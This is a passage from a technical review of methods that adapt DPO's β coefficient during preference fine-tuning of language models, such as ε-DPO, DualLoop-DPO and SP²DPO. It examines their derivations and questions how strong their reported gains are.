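Lee and colleagues' ε-DPO also adjusts β for individual pairs, but it does so by checking whether the policy would separate the two responses better if β were slightly smaller or larger.

Retraining at each β is impractical, so the method approximates the policies at nearby values. For a whole response, the optimal policy at β/λ is proportional to the optimal policy at β raised to the power λ, times the reference raised to the power 1 − λ. The method applies this relation token by token. If f and f_ref are the logits of the current policy and the reference, the logits at the smaller coefficient β/(1+ε) are about (1+ε)f − εf_ref, and those at the larger coefficient β/(1−ε) are about (1−ε)f + εf_ref. A preference pair gets the smaller coefficient if the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one rise steadily as β falls, and the larger one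 if they rise steadily as β grows. Otherwise, it keeps the current β. The average of these coefficients over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

For small ε, this test can be written in terms of the margin. It lowers β when

$$\Delta>K_w-K_l,$$

where K_w and K_l are the KL divergences from the reference at each token, added up along the preferred and rejected responses. (This is an original derivation from the approximation above.) A long preferred response accumulates a larger K_w, so length can affect the decision even when quality does not.

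The test often moves β in the opposite direction from β-DPO. Lee and colleagues found that the pairs whose β it raises have smaller margins on average. They see this as a strength because a larger β gives more gradient to pairs the model does not clearly separate. They also argue that a large margin does not always mean an easy pair. In one of their examples, the preferred answer to a question about the singer Bessie Smith only lists Wikipedia links, but the pair's margin is 88. They object that β-DPO would raise β for this pair and so increase the gradient on a bad label. But at β = 0.1 the pair is far past the threshold of 1.28, whether or not the 88 already includes the factor β, so raising β would shrink its gradient.

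It is unclear how much adapting β to individual pairs contributes. At the chosen ε of 0.01, the coefficients within one batch differ by at most about 2%, but the shared β can drift much further. If the test lowers β for 70% of pairs, raises it for 20% and leaves it unchanged for 10%, the shared β falls by 0.5% per update, or roughly tenfold over one pass through 60,000 pairs in batches of 128. A run in which β declined on the same schedule regardless of the pairs would show whether the test matters.

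### DualLoop-DPO: uncertainty and measured KL

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, brings the KL target to DPO and adds a faster adjustment on top. The coefficient used for a batch is

$$\beta_{\rm total}=\beta_{\rm base}\,(1+4\tilde H),$$

where H̃ is the batch's entropy, used as a measure of how uncertain the model is. A smoothed measurement of the KL divergence then moves β_base slowly:

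$$\beta_{\rm base}\leftarrow\beta_{\rm base}\,\exp\!\Big(0.01\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\rm smooth}-0.04}{0.04}\Big).$$

The base value of β starts at 0.1, stays between 0.05 and 2, and does not change when the error is below 10%. If the smoothed divergence is 0.06, the base rises by 0.5%. An entropy of 0.5 immediately triples β.

The two loops depend on different effects of β. Chai writes that a high β amplifies updates and causes drift from the reference, and the fast loop relies on this to learn more from uncertain batches. The slow loop raises β when the policy has drifted too far, which makes sense only if a high β keeps the policy close to the reference. Both effects can occur, at different stages, because of the threshold at 1.28. But many pairs may never reach that threshold in a run of only 120 steps, and the slow loop could then speed up the drift it is supposed to stop.

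### How far to trust the gains

| | β-DPO | ε-DPO | DualLoop-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters; Mistral, 7 billion; Llama 3, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion; Llama 3, 8 billion; Gemma 2, 2 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
| Preference data | Anthropic's dialogues, Reddit summaries, UltraChat | UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogues | About 300 UltraFeedback pairs |
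| Main gain over DPO | 2.6 and 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 | 8.8 and 6.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 | Preferred in 86% of comparisons |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ by default | Searched over four values for ε-DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ for every method |
| Added cost | Almost no computation; skips 20% of each batch | No extra forward passes; needs the reference's full logits | Entropy and KL measurements |

The AlpacaEval 2 gains are length-controlled and refer to Mistral and Llama 3 in that order.

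The baselines are the weakest part of this evidence. With Mistral, Wu and colleagues measured 21.0% for ordinary DPO and 23.6% for β-DPO. Lee and colleagues list ordinary DPO at 26.8% for the same model and benchmark, although both papers follow the settings of SimPO's developers. The 5.8-point gap between the two baselines is more than twice the 2.6-point gain from β-DPO.

Lee and colleagues took their baseline scores from earlier reports. For their own method, ε-DPO, they fixed the starting β at 0.01, which those reports had found best for DPO, and tried four learning rates and three values of ε. The baseline had therefore been tuned, but in a separate search. ε-DPO did not score highest in every comparison. On Arena-Hard with Mistral, it scored 17.2%, while SimPO scored 21.0%.

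Kruzhilov showed that under SGD, changing β also changes the size of the update, so using the same learning rate does not isolate β's other effects. Adam cancels the scaling from a constant β, but not from one that varies between batches. A batch with twice the coefficient contributes up to twice as much to Adam's running average of the gradient, so rules that vary β between batches also change how much each batch counts.

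Only Lee and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence. They trained Gemma 2 on Anthropic's dialogues at four values of β with a single learning rate, and used a small reward model as the judge. The best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model. At equal KL divergence, ε-DPO had a clearer advantage over TR-DPO, which repeatedly replaces the reference policy during training, than over DPO. The plot did not include β-DPO.

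Chai's comparison is the least reliable of the three. It used one random seed and tested only fixed β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The largest did best, and the fast loop can easily raise β above 0.2, so a fixed β of 0.3 or 0.5 might have closed some of the gap. The win rates are also hard to reconcile. The fixed β of 0.2 beat the untrained model in 88% of comparisons, averaged over two judges, and DualLoop-DPO beat the fixed β in 86%. If a single quality score explained the judges' choices, DualLoop-DPO should have beaten the untrained model about 98% of the time, but it did so 87% of the time. On safety prompts from Anthropic's dialogues, it won only 30.5% of comparisons with the untrained model.

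### Independent comparisons and rival rules

Chai also compared DualLoop-DPO with the two earlier adaptive methods. GPT-4o-mini preferred DualLoop-DPO to each of them in 91% of comparisons, but Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred it in only 64%. Batches of four pairs put β-DPO at a disadvantage, because an average over four pairs is four times as noisy as one over the usual 64.

Rho reports a net win rate about 5% above β-DPO's when a 7-billion-parameter model summarizes Reddit posts. Its method keeps β fixed and weights each pair's loss using the reward difference estimated by a separate reward model, which must be trained first. For hard pairs, if labels come in the proportions the reward model predicts, the weights make DPO fit c times the estimated difference, with c above 1. This has the same effect as dividing β by c. For easy pairs, c is below 1 to shrink the fitted difference, but a safeguard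 against very large weights undoes most of the reduction. In a calculation made for this report with c = 0.5, an easy pair with an estimated difference of 4 has a fitted difference of 3.9 instead of the intended 2.

*DynamicPO* (2026) applied β-DPO's rule to a recommendation system, and performance fell. It instead uses a separate β for each rejected item, based on how close that item's likelihood is to the preferred item's. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which trains a safety filter for Chinese text, also sets β for each example, but raises it as the reward gap grows, as β-DPO does.

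All these rules adjust β in response to the model during training, whereas *SP²DPO* sets β for each pair before training starts. Three language models, each with three prompts, rate how large the difference between two responses is and how confident they are that the label is right. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and β is 0.03 plus 0.27 times their product. UltraFeedback's 59,960 pairs require about 540,000 ratings. On AlpacaEval 2, the method beat DPO with a tuned β on two of four models. This is a modest gain for so many ratings, although they can be reused in every later run.

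The method sets β to 0.22 for a serious error rated 0.8 with confidence 0.9, and to 0.057 for a stylistic quibble rated 0.2 with confidence 0.5. The serious pair therefore starts with about four times the gradient. But if people agree equally often on both pairs and training runs to the minimum, it ends with about a quarter of the other pair's margin, so the method emphasises important pairs only because training stops early.

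Some researchers have tried similar ideas with verifiable rewards. *expo* (2026) multiplies GRPO's β by a bounded function of the model's accuracy on the current batch. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains a model to locate items on a screen, multiplies β by each response's reward divided by the maximum reward. A response with zero reward therefore has no KL penalty, however far it is from what the reference model would produce.

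### Is there still one objective?

With a single β, DPO targets the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective. If the policy is flexible enough, DPO still has an optimal policy as its target when β varies by prompt, because the objective is an average over prompts and each prompt can have its own coefficient and optimal policy.

Pairs that share a prompt can require incompatible margins if their coefficients differ. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 0.1, the pairs A–B and B–C each require a margin of 10, which puts A and C 20 apart. But if the pair A–C has β = 0.2, it requires a margin of 10. No policy can satisfy all three, so DPO finds a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears. Datasets with one pair per prompt, such as the version of UltraFeedback used for SP²DPO, avoid this direct conflict, but different coefficients may still interfere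 through shared parameters.

*AdaDPO* uses a separate β for each response in a pair. DPO's derivation from the KL-penalised objective does not hold in this case, because subtracting one response's reward from the other's no longer cancels the β log Z(x) term.

When β depends on the policy's own margin, the rule also changes the reward that DPO fits. For example, β-DPO's formula can be applied to single pairs, again with α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1. From a normal start, and measured at the base coefficient, a true reward difference of 0.2 becomes 0.33, a difference of 1 stays at 1, and a difference of 3 becomes 1.9. The rule compresses the reward scale, much as IPO does, so some of its benefit may come from limiting large margins. *MixDPO* (2026) builds the variation into the preference model by treating β as a random quantity with a distribution across the population, on the grounds that people differ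 in how strongly they hold their preferences.
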